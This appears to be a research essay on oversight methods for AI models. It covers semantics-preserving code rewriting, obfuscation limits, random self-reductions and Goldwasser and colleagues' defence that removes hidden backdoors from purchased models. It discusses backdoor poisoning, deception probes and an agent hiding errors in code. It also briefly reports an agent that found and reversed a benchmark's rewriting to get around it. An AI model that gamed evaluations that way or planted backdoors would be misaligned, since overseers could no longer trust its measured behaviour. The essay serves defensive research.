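Renaming a variable throughout a program, swapping two statements that don't depend on each other, or adding a line that never runs doesn't change what the program computes. In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) define two versions of a code base as equivalent if, on every input, they return the same value or raise the same error, have the same outside effects, and either both stop or both run forever. This relation is transitive, so a program is still equivalent to the original after a thousand rewrites that each preserve equivalence, whereas a chain of English paraphrases has no such guarantee.

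The rules can fail in real code. In Python, a + b equals b + a if both are numbers, but not if they are text, because the plus sign joins text in order. Some programs also inspect their own structure, so even a line that never runs can change what they do. Mahmud and colleagues applied each of 14 rules wherever it fitted in three large projects, and the outcomes of all of the roughly 43,000 tests stayed the same. They call this evidence rather than proof, because tests don't cover every input.

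Recognising equivalent programs is much harder than producing them. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Leaking data is one property that no procedure can always detect. Adding a last line that sends a private file to a stranger turns any harmless program into one that leaks exactly when the original finishes, so a perfect leak detector would solve the halting problem.

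No mechanical set of correct rewriting rules can therefore connect every pair of equivalent programs. If one did, it could be used to solve the halting problem. Given a program with no input or output, one could run it while searching all chains of rewrites for one that turns it into an empty endless loop. Either the program would stop or the search would succeed. Consider a program that looks for positive whole numbers with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ and n greater than 2, and stops if it finds any. It is equivalent to an empty endless loop, but rewriting it as one would amount to proving Fermat's Last Theorem.

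A random rewrite therefore samples only part of the equivalence class, usually a part close to the original. The generator that Mahmud and colleagues used picks three of their 14 rules, chooses files at random and applies each rule at 70% of the places where it could apply. The resulting distribution is well defined but depends on the starting code. Two sorting programs that use different methods would produce different sets of variants, and a model's errors could cluster in one of those sets.

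Drawing a random program from scratch is no easier than drawing a random question. Hardly any random strings are valid code. A grammar can generate valid programs, but most of them would crash or do nothing interesting. Nobody has a definition of "useful program" precise enough to sample from.

### Obfuscation as the ideal rewriter

An ideal rewriter would produce variants whose distribution depended only on what the program does. Since 2001, cryptographers have studied something close to this, called indistinguishability obfuscation. *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (Goldwasser and Rothblum, 2007) defines it for circuits, which are programs with a fixed number of input bits and no loops. The obfuscator turns a circuit into another that computes the same function and is at most polynomially larger. If two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient test can tell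 their obfuscated versions apart. If the sizes differ, a programmer can pad the smaller circuit to match.

For some simple programs, the two sets of obfuscated versions can be exactly the same. One example is an ordered decision diagram, a flow chart that checks the input bits in a fixed order. Each function has a unique smallest diagram, which is easy to compute if the original is reasonably small. Outputting the smallest diagram removes every trace of how the programmer drew the original. But the result isn't random, so an overseer would have only one version to ask about. If P = NP, the same approach works for all circuits.

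Otherwise, an efficient obfuscator probably cannot make the two distributions identical. Goldwasser and Rothblum prove that if one made them even nearly identical, for formulas with three-part clauses, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. The proof is short when the distributions are exactly identical. To show that a formula φ is unsatisfiable, take a formula ψ of the same size that is obviously unsatisfiable. Both are false on every input, so the obfuscator produces the same distribution for both, and some choice of coin tosses gives identical outputs. Those coin tosses are a short proof that φ is unsatisfiable, because the obfuscator preserves behaviour and the outputs could never match if φ were satisfiable.

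Cryptographers have therefore settled for obfuscated versions that no efficient test can tell apart. They can build such obfuscators from well-studied assumptions, but quantum computers would break these constructions. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) report in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* that the lattice-based alternatives all rest on new assumptions, many of them already broken. Practical use is also some way off. PSE's *Machina iO*, the roadmap of a project to make obfuscation practical, lists the project as 10% complete. For programs with inputs of unlimited length, the security guarantee is narrower. In *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO*, Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) construct a scheme that protects only pairs of programs whose equivalence can be proved in a particular weak theory of arithmetic.

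Even a fast and secure obfuscator would be a poor tool for oversight. Its output would look unlike any code that programmers write, so a model's error rate on ordinary code could not be used to estimate its error rate on the queries. Obfuscation can also make a question about a program's behaviour impossible to answer. A standard argument in cryptography shows this with four programs, padded to the same size, and a one-to-one function G that stretches a short random password into a much longer string that looks random.

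1. Program A leaks data if the user types the random password p, which is written in its code.
2. Program B contains G(p) instead. It applies G to whatever the user types and leaks if the result is G(p).
3. Program C is the same as B, but with a truly random string in place of G(p).
4. Program D never leaks.

A and B behave identically, so nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart. Nobody can efficiently tell the obfuscated versions of B and C apart either, because G(p) looks random. Almost no long strings are outputs of G, so C almost certainly never leaks and behaves exactly like D. An obfuscated A is therefore indistinguishable from an obfuscated D, although anyone who reads the original code of A can see the leak.

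Even a model that could read obfuscated code might be wrong about every obfuscated version of a program, because all the versions behave the same way. As with rewordings of a question, a vote across versions is sure to work only if programs with exactly this behaviour are common enough in the training distribution, and few behaviours are that common.

### How code models respond to rewriting

Researchers have mostly tested milder changes, such as a programmer might make. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) showed 14 models short Python functions and asked what each function would return for a given input. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both got 99.24% right on the original code. After changes such as reordering operands, swapping loop types and adding dead code, Gemini 3 Pro got 95.79% right and GPT-5.2 got 76.40%. With common but unrelated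 words as variable names, Gemini 3 Pro got 98.37% and GPT-5.2 got 75.75%.

Rewriting may explain less of GPT-5.2's fall in accuracy than it appears to. In another test, Spiess and colleagues left the functions alone and added instructions about types and errors to the prompt. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the original inputs then fell from 99.12% to 76.17%, almost the same as its 75.98% on altered inputs. Perhaps it had partly memorised the published benchmark in its usual format, and its real accuracy is about 76%, but Spiess and colleagues did not test this explanation. Whatever the cause, a developer who relied on the published benchmark would have estimated an error rate below 1%, when the rate on rewritten queries was about 24%.

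Mahmud and colleagues tested agents that fix bugs in whole code bases. They combined four models with two scaffolds (the software through which a model reads files and runs commands) and two benchmarks, and ran each agent 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 rewritten versions. The success rate was lower on the rewritten code in 13 of the 16 combinations, significantly so in six. The largest drop was 6.7 percentage points, and three of the 26 tasks accounted for about two thirds of it. A vote over rewritten versions would be least reliable on tasks like these, where many versions cause the agent to fail.

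Some agents noticed the rewriting. One, using the model MiniMax M2.5, found the changes in the latest entry of the project's history and reversed them before fixing the bug, so the rewriting did not hide the original code from it.

A model's size is a poor guide to how fragile it is. Most of the 11 small open models that Spiess and colleagues tested lost only a few percentage points, but small models lost much more on some other tasks. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) had two small open models write checks for hardware designs. Adding redundant parentheses to the designs made 21.8% of one model's correct answers wrong, and 27.0% of the other's. Renaming raised one model's overall accuracy by an estimated 9.8 points, even though it made 19.5% of the model's correct answers wrong. In *HEJ-Robust* (2026), larger models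 often lost more than smaller ones. Renaming local variables there reduced the success of program-repair models by 50.5% to 57.31%, probably because they had learned to rely on familiar names. However, *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models trained to fill in missing code coped well with renaming and reordering.

Long chains of rewrites preserve a program's behaviour, but they also take the code further from anything in the training data. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) measured the effect on systems that judge whether two programs do the same thing. On one dataset, inserting unnecessary declarations lowered their accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 100, by a median of 1.93 points after one round and 27.05 after four. The type of rewrite mattered even more. CodeBERT, an early code model, lost 74.27 points when the rewrites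 added redundant code, but only 0.12 when they reordered statements. If an overseer used only harmless rules like reordering, the rewrites would be unlikely to correct a model's mistakes, because they barely affect its answers.

Finding security flaws is the task closest to asking whether code leaks data. *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI coding tools, compared seven models on this task and tried to mislead them by editing the code. The models' resistance to these edits varied widely and had little to do with their accuracy on unmodified code. A developer would therefore have to measure the error rate on rewritten code rather than infer it from accuracy on the original.

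### Finding algebraic rules automatically

None of this matters if the question asks for a value and an algebraic rule links the function's values. The linear and polynomial reductions call a program without reading its code, so the protection that Erata, Chiu and colleagues designed for encryption hardware doesn't depend on how the device carries out each operation. The user does need the rule, and Bitween, which Erata, Paradise and colleagues built, looks for one by running the program.

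1. Bitween starts with a list of queries, by default x + r, x − r, x·r, x and r.
2. It draws random values of x and r, runs the program on every query, and multiplies the results together in all combinations of up to two or three factors.
3. It uses linear regression to look for fixed coefficients that make a sum of these products match one of the program's values in every sample. It then discards products with coefficients near zero and fits the rest again.
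4. It rounds the coefficients to simple fractions and tries to prove the resulting identity with SymPy, a computer algebra program.

From 15 samples, Bitween found this rule for the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)):

σ(x) = σ(x + r)(σ(r) − 1) / (2σ(x + r)σ(r) − σ(x + r) − σ(r))

If σ(x) is a probability, its odds, σ(x)/(1 − σ(x)), are eˣ. The formula works because adding r to x multiplies the odds by eʳ, so dividing the odds at x + r by the odds at r gives the odds at x. For example, if σ(x + r) is 6/7 and σ(r) is 2/3, the odds are 6 and 2. Their ratio is 3, so σ(x) is 3/4, which matches the formula's result.

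Erata and colleagues tested Bitween on 80 functions. Using linear regression, it found at least one reduction for 43 of them (54%), in an average of five seconds. Three more elaborate search methods did worse, finding reductions for between 32% and 51% of the functions.

Other queries can make a rule easier to find. For f(x) = e^(x²), linear regression found nothing with the default queries, but the query √(x² + r²) gives a simple rule, f(x)·f(r) = f(√(x² + r²)). In the language-model version, a model proposes such queries and passes them to Bitween for fitting and checking. If an identity fails the check, SymPy returns what remains after simplification, which often indicates what the identity is missing. Erata and colleagues also ran each model without these tools.

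| Model | Functions with a reduction, model alone | Functions with a reduction, with Bitween | Failed identities, model alone | Failed identities, with Bitween |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62% | 59% | 112 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 66% | 153 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 64% | 80% | 172 | 26 |

With the tools, every model's proposals became more reliable, but only the two Claude models covered more functions. Claude Opus 4.1 gained the most, from 250 reductions to 793.

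Even this version found nothing for 16 functions, including five of the six inverse trigonometric and hyperbolic functions and GELU, a function common in neural networks. Some of these functions have simple rules. The base-2 logarithm satisfies log₂(x) = log₂(xr) − log₂(r), the same rule that Bitween found for the natural logarithm. All eleven identities that Claude Opus 4.1 proposed for it failed the check, so the check may be at fault. The search also failed on f(x) = log(1 + x), which satisfies f(x) + f(r) = f(x + r + xr). Erata and colleagues warn that a failed search doesn't show that no reduction exists.

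A proven identity also isn't a full random self-reduction, because the 80 functions take real numbers, which Bitween mostly samples between −10 and 10. The distribution of x + r therefore depends on x, as it does for whole numbers that don't wrap around. The query √(x² + r²) is worse, because it can never be smaller than x. Either rule could give wrong answers if the program's errors fall on the inputs it queries.

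Besides functions of a single number, Erata and colleagues tested Bitween on 17 functions of matrices, quaternions and other algebraic objects. The version with Claude Opus 4.1 found reductions for all 17. For example, the determinant of a product of two matrices is the product of their determinants, so a user can multiply a matrix by a random invertible one, ask for the determinants of the product and the random matrix, and divide the first by the second.

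### Why leaks don't combine like numbers

A similar search for the question "Does this program leak data?" would need a way to combine programs. Running P and then R (assuming both finish) gives a program that leaks if either does. If R leaks, the combined program leaks whether or not P does, so its answer reveals nothing about P. A recovery rule like the one for true and false statements would need a combined program that leaks when exactly one of P and R does.

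No mechanical procedure can take every pair of programs P and R and build a program that leaks if and only if exactly one of them does. Suppose R is known to leak. The combined program would then leak exactly when P doesn't. Running both P and the combined program on more and more inputs, for longer and longer, would eventually make one of them leak. That would settle whether P leaks, which contradicts Rice's theorem. The argument rules out only this recovery rule, not every reduction. An overseer could still ask a model in English whether exactly one of the two programs leaks, but that is a parity question, with all the difficulties of hiding P and grading the answer.

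An overseer can sometimes avoid asking about a program's behaviour. Suppose an AI agent writes code for multiplication modulo n and hides errors on a few chosen inputs. Finding them by reading the code may be very hard. Instead, the overseer can test the code on random inputs and then run it only inside the reduction, which returns the right product for every input with high probability. Most software, such as a web server, has no algebraic rule linking its outputs for different inputs. Even for multiplication, the reduction corrects only the returned value. The agent's code could still send private data to a stranger, so the overseer would also have to run it without network access.

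## Classifiers whose true labels are nearly linear or polynomial

Multiplication modulo n has an exact rule linking its answers. Most machine-learning models predict things that follow no exact rule, such as house prices or which tax returns are fraudulent. Goldwasser and colleagues, whose wrapper for modular addition appeared earlier, made the main attempt to apply random self-reduction to such models. They aimed to counter backdoors, which are faults that someone deliberately hides in a model.

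In their example, a tax agency buys a fraud-screening model from an outside company. The model is right 90% of the time, but the company has built in a secret list of people whose returns always pass. Or the company sells tax evaders a tiny change, such as a different abbreviation in their street address, that makes the model approve their return. In 2022 Goldwasser and three co-authors proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are undetectable by any efficient test. The new defence therefore removes backdoors without looking for them, which Goldwasser and colleagues compare to washing one's hands to remove germs that nobody can see.

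### What the defence assumes and promises

The attacker may supply any model whose average error is low enough. The defence has to turn every such model into nearly the same clean model, which depends only on the true labels and the distribution of inputs. A global version outputs the entire clean model, while a local version returns only its answer for one chosen input, which can take much less computation.

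This promise differs from the worst-case guarantee of an ordinary random self-reduction because the clean model only has to be accurate on average. If the true labels follow a linear rule with a few exceptions, the defence applies the rule to the exceptions too and mislabels them. The attacker can't choose which inputs the clean model gets wrong, but an overseer's most important question may be one of them.

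The defender can check the model's average error on a modest number of random labelled examples. The other condition is that the true labels lie close to a linear function, a polynomial or some other function with a usable structure. The defender usually can't fully verify this assumption about the world. A similar assumption about the model would be useless, because the attacker builds the model and could violate it on the inputs that matter. But the attacker can't control, for example, whether house prices are roughly linear in floor area. The recovery rule also relates correct answers to one another, so the true labels themselves must have the structure.

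### Linear labels

Suppose each input is a point in n-dimensional space, drawn uniformly from a bounded convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points). The defender wants the label of a target x\*. Subtracting a random point from x\* doesn't give a uniform query, just as it doesn't with whole numbers that don't wrap around, and the result may lie outside the region.

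Goldwasser and colleagues instead draw two points that lie on a line with x\*, by a method they call correlated sampling.

1. Draw a point x uniformly from the region.
2. Draw the line from x\* through x to the region's edge, and call its length t.
3. Pick a second point x′ on that line, at distance t·U^(1/n) from x\*, where U is a random number between 0 and 1.

Each of the two points, taken alone, is uniform over the region, whatever x\* is. Picking x′ uniformly along the line would not make it uniform over the region. If the region is a ball centred at x\*, half of the points picked that way would lie within half the radius, but in ten dimensions that inner ball holds only about a thousandth of the volume. The exponent 1/n corrects for this by moving x′ further from x\*.

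A linear function is still linear along the line, so two values determine the third. If x and x′ lie at distances r and r′ from the target, then

f(x\*) = (r·f(x′) − r′·f(x)) / (r − r′)

For example, suppose the model predicts 29 at distance 0.9 and 26 at distance 0.6. The prediction falls by 3 over a distance of 0.3, so the line reaches 20 at the target.

The defender repeats this with fresh points, discards pairs that lie too close together, and takes the median of the results. The model might predict a billion on a backdoored input, but that won't distort the median as long as most of the results are sound. The theorem allows the model to be arbitrarily wrong on up to 1% of inputs. With the constants in the proof, about 10,000 queries make the chance of failure less than one in a million, regardless of the inputs' dimension. Fitting a new linear model would take at least about as many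 labelled examples as there are dimensions, while this method needs labelled examples only to check the model's error.

The weak point is that small errors in the predictions cause larger errors in the result. In the example, changing the prediction of 26 to 26.1 moves the result from 20 to 20.3. The effect is far larger in high dimensions, where nearly all of the volume is close to the edge. In 100 dimensions, half of all points lie between 98.6% and 99.7% of the way along their line, so small errors in two neighbouring values are magnified over a long distance. The theorem guarantees a result within δ of the linear rule only if, on 99% of inputs, the true labels are within δ/(20n) of both the rule and the model's predictions. Recovering a house price to within $1,000 from 100 measurements would require both the model and the linear rule to match actual prices to within 50 cents for 99%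 of houses.

The attacker can still put the answer anywhere within that margin of δ. Goldwasser and colleagues remove this bias in a second version, which assumes that the noise in the true labels is symmetric and independent of the input. It estimates the bias by comparing the model's predictions with some true labels, then subtracts it. The loss of precision also grows more slowly than n. But this result concerns very large n. With the published constants, the stated bound on the failure probability drops below 1 only with more than 10¹⁷ labelled examples.

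### Polynomial labels

For a polynomial of degree d, the defender draws d + 1 points on the line instead of two, each uniform over the region, and fits a polynomial through the model's answers. This is Lipton's reduction with real numbers in place of numbers modulo a prime. The model can be arbitrarily wrong on up to one input in 20d, and the number of queries again doesn't depend on n.

The precision requirement becomes extreme. On most inputs, the model's predictions must be more precise than the answer the defender wants, by the factor given in the table. The true labels must match the polynomial to the same precision.

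| Dimensions | Linear | Degree 2 | Degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 41 million | 1.5 trillion |
| 100 | 2,000 | 4.1 billion | 1.5 quadrillion |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 410 billion | 1.5 quintillion |

A better proof might improve these constants, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that much of the loss is unavoidable if the defender sees only the model's answers and wants the value of the true polynomial. For example, on a ball of radius 1, the true polynomial might be 0 everywhere, or it might be 1 − |x|², where |x| is the distance from the centre, which falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the edge. In 100 dimensions, the second polynomial is below 0.1 on 99.5% of the ball, so a model that always answers 0 is accurate to within 0.1 on at least that much of the ball, whichever polynomial is true. The defender can't tell from the model's answers whether the true value at the centre is 0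 or 1.

Lipton's original reduction avoids this problem because an answer modulo a prime is either right or wrong. If all the answers are right, the result is exact for any number of variables.

### Yes/no labels and parities

The linear and polynomial results are about numerical labels. For yes/no labels, Goldwasser and colleagues use Fourier analysis, which here means writing a function as a weighted sum of parities. Suppose n yes/no facts describe each input, coded as 1 and −1, and every combination is equally likely. The parity of a set of facts is the product of their values. For example, the majority vote of three facts is

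½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

The method requires the true labels to be close to a function whose nonzero weights all have absolute value at least some τ. For the majority vote, τ is ½, even if 997 of the 1,000 facts in a list have no effect.

The defender first runs the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which queries the model and finds every parity that has a large weight in its answers. If the model errs on at most a fraction (τ/12)² of inputs, each of its weights is within τ/3 of the true one. The parities that matter then have weights of at least 2τ/3 in the model, and all the others have at most τ/3. Every sufficiently accurate model therefore yields the same list of parities, with or without a backdoor. The defender estimates the weights from fresh labelled examples and discards the model, so the result doesn't depend on anything the attacker chose, except with negligible probability.

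This security is stronger than in the linear case, but accuracy is guaranteed only on average. The new classifier's error rate can be about four times the limit set for the old one. That limit is already strict, at one error in 576 inputs for the majority vote and about one in 38 million for decision trees that check up to ten of 1,024 facts. But the method runs in polynomial time, whereas computer scientists conjecture that no polynomial-time method can learn functions of this kind from random examples alone.

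Of the three versions, this one comes closest to questions that people ask, because each query is a combination of true and false facts rather than a case like (7, 4). But the combinations have to be uniformly random, so a quarter of them would describe a taxpayer who is both under 18 and over 65. A company that tested its model on real tax returns would know little about its error rate on such cases.

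### Why the distribution has to be known

All three results require inputs that are uniform over a known set. Goldwasser and colleagues use a theorem that Vitaly Feldman proved in 2009 to explain why some such restriction is needed. Feldman showed that if a learning method has to work for every distribution of inputs, querying the labels of chosen inputs gives it almost no advantage over random labelled examples. The learner can draw a sample large enough to represent the distribution, then run the method as if the sample contained every possible input. It knows every label in the sample, so it can answer the method's queries itself.

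If the supplied model gives every input its true label, cleaning it amounts to learning the true labels with the help of queries. By Feldman's theorem, this is about as hard as learning them from random examples, so a defence that worked for every distribution would take about as much work as training a new model. The theorem does not rule out doing better with access to the model's weights.

A known distribution isn't enough if the labels have no structure. If each label were a coin toss, an answer about one input would reveal nothing about any other, and the defender could do no better than store the answers received and guess the rest. Lists of unrelated facts are much like this, since knowing that Lima is the capital of Peru doesn't help decide whether helium is a metal.

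### Why querying nearby is not enough

Randomized smoothing is an older defence that also wraps a model without inspecting it. It makes small random changes to the input, queries the model on each altered version and combines the answers. This protects well against an attacker who can only alter the input slightly, because the model is usually right on most of the surrounding points.

An attacker who builds the model can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of the target. If the region is a ball in 100 dimensions, a ball around the target with a tenth of the region's radius contains at most about one part in 10¹⁰⁰ of its volume. The model could be wrong everywhere in that smaller ball without any accuracy test detecting it. Correlated sampling spreads its queries across the whole region, where the model's measured accuracy applies. Rewording a question is a form of smoothing, because every paraphrase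 stays close to the original meaning.

### Later work on hidden faults

Two recent papers on hidden faults cite the method without extending it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies backdoors that an attacker plants by mislabelling training data. Any training procedure that installs such a backdoor has to learn which inputs trigger it, so a defender with as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used can learn this by running the same procedure.

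Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one test, the backdoor fired when the number at a secret position in a list of 16 was large. The attacker's models recognised the trigger with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, neither the attacker's models nor the defender's did better than chance. An overseer who suspects a model of lying about certain questions usually has no labelled examples of the lies. Kaneko did not test the approach of Goldwasser and colleagues, but calls it the natural response when representative examples of the trigger can't be obtained.

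In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) give some theoretical support for doing extra computation on each input, as the local methods do. They construct a task for which, under cryptographic assumptions, a defender who does more computation after seeing the input can resist attacks that defeat every fixed model trained with similar compute and limited in the compute it uses per input. The task is artificial, and the defender trains the model instead of receiving it from an attacker.

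### Sentences as vectors

An overseer could try to apply the linear method to English questions, because language models already turn text into vectors. The overseer would embed the question, draw random points on lines through it, and combine the model's answers at those points.

Some concepts seem to correspond to directions in a model's internal space. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, to detect deception by Llama 3.3 70B. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses in their tests, but they still judged it too weak for a robust defence. Other concepts don't fit a single direction. Also in 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that some models represent the days of the week in a circle and use that circle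 to work out answers such as which day comes two days after Monday.

The linear method's theorem requires the true answers to be linear in the vectors. Even a perfect probe would not guarantee this, because it shows only what a model represents. If the suspect model also produces the vectors, its designer can give the important question a vector at which a false answer fits the linear function.

The overseer could get the vectors from a separate model, but then the truth is unlikely to be linear in them. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that a flat boundary in n dimensions has only an even chance of separating 2n randomly labelled points. For vectors of 1,000 numbers, that is 2,000 points, far fewer than 100,000 unrelated facts. The separate model could avoid this limit if it had learned the facts and encoded their truth in the vectors, but the overseer would then be trusting that it had learned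 them correctly and encoded them faithfully. This argument applies to unrelated facts and doesn't rule out structure in narrower kinds of question.

Yes/no answers also cause difficulty because a linear function that is 0 at one point and 1 at another takes every value in between. If nearly all the labels in a convex region are 0 or 1 and lie very close to a linear function, almost all of them must be the same.

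People's graded judgements, such as how polite a message is on a scale from 0 to 100, are far too inconsistent for a random self-reduction. With 1,000 dimensions, recovering a rating to within one point would require people's ratings to follow a linear rule to within 0.00005 points for 99% of inputs.

Even if the labels are suitable, the queries are a problem, because sentence embeddings are isolated points and a line through two of them will almost never pass through a third. No sentence lies halfway between "the agent deleted the backup" and "Lima is the capital of Peru". An overseer could feed the intermediate vector into a classifier that accepts vectors, but an error rate measured on real sentences doesn't apply to that vector. Correlated sampling would have to produce linked points that each follow the distribution of real text, and nobody has published a way to do this. Erata and colleagues,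 who automated the search for reductions, define their learning problem only for uniform inputs.

Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence. They suggest that access to a model's weights might allow more sophisticated reductions than querying it as a black box. They also leave open whether broader families of distributions common in real data have enough structure for the method to work.
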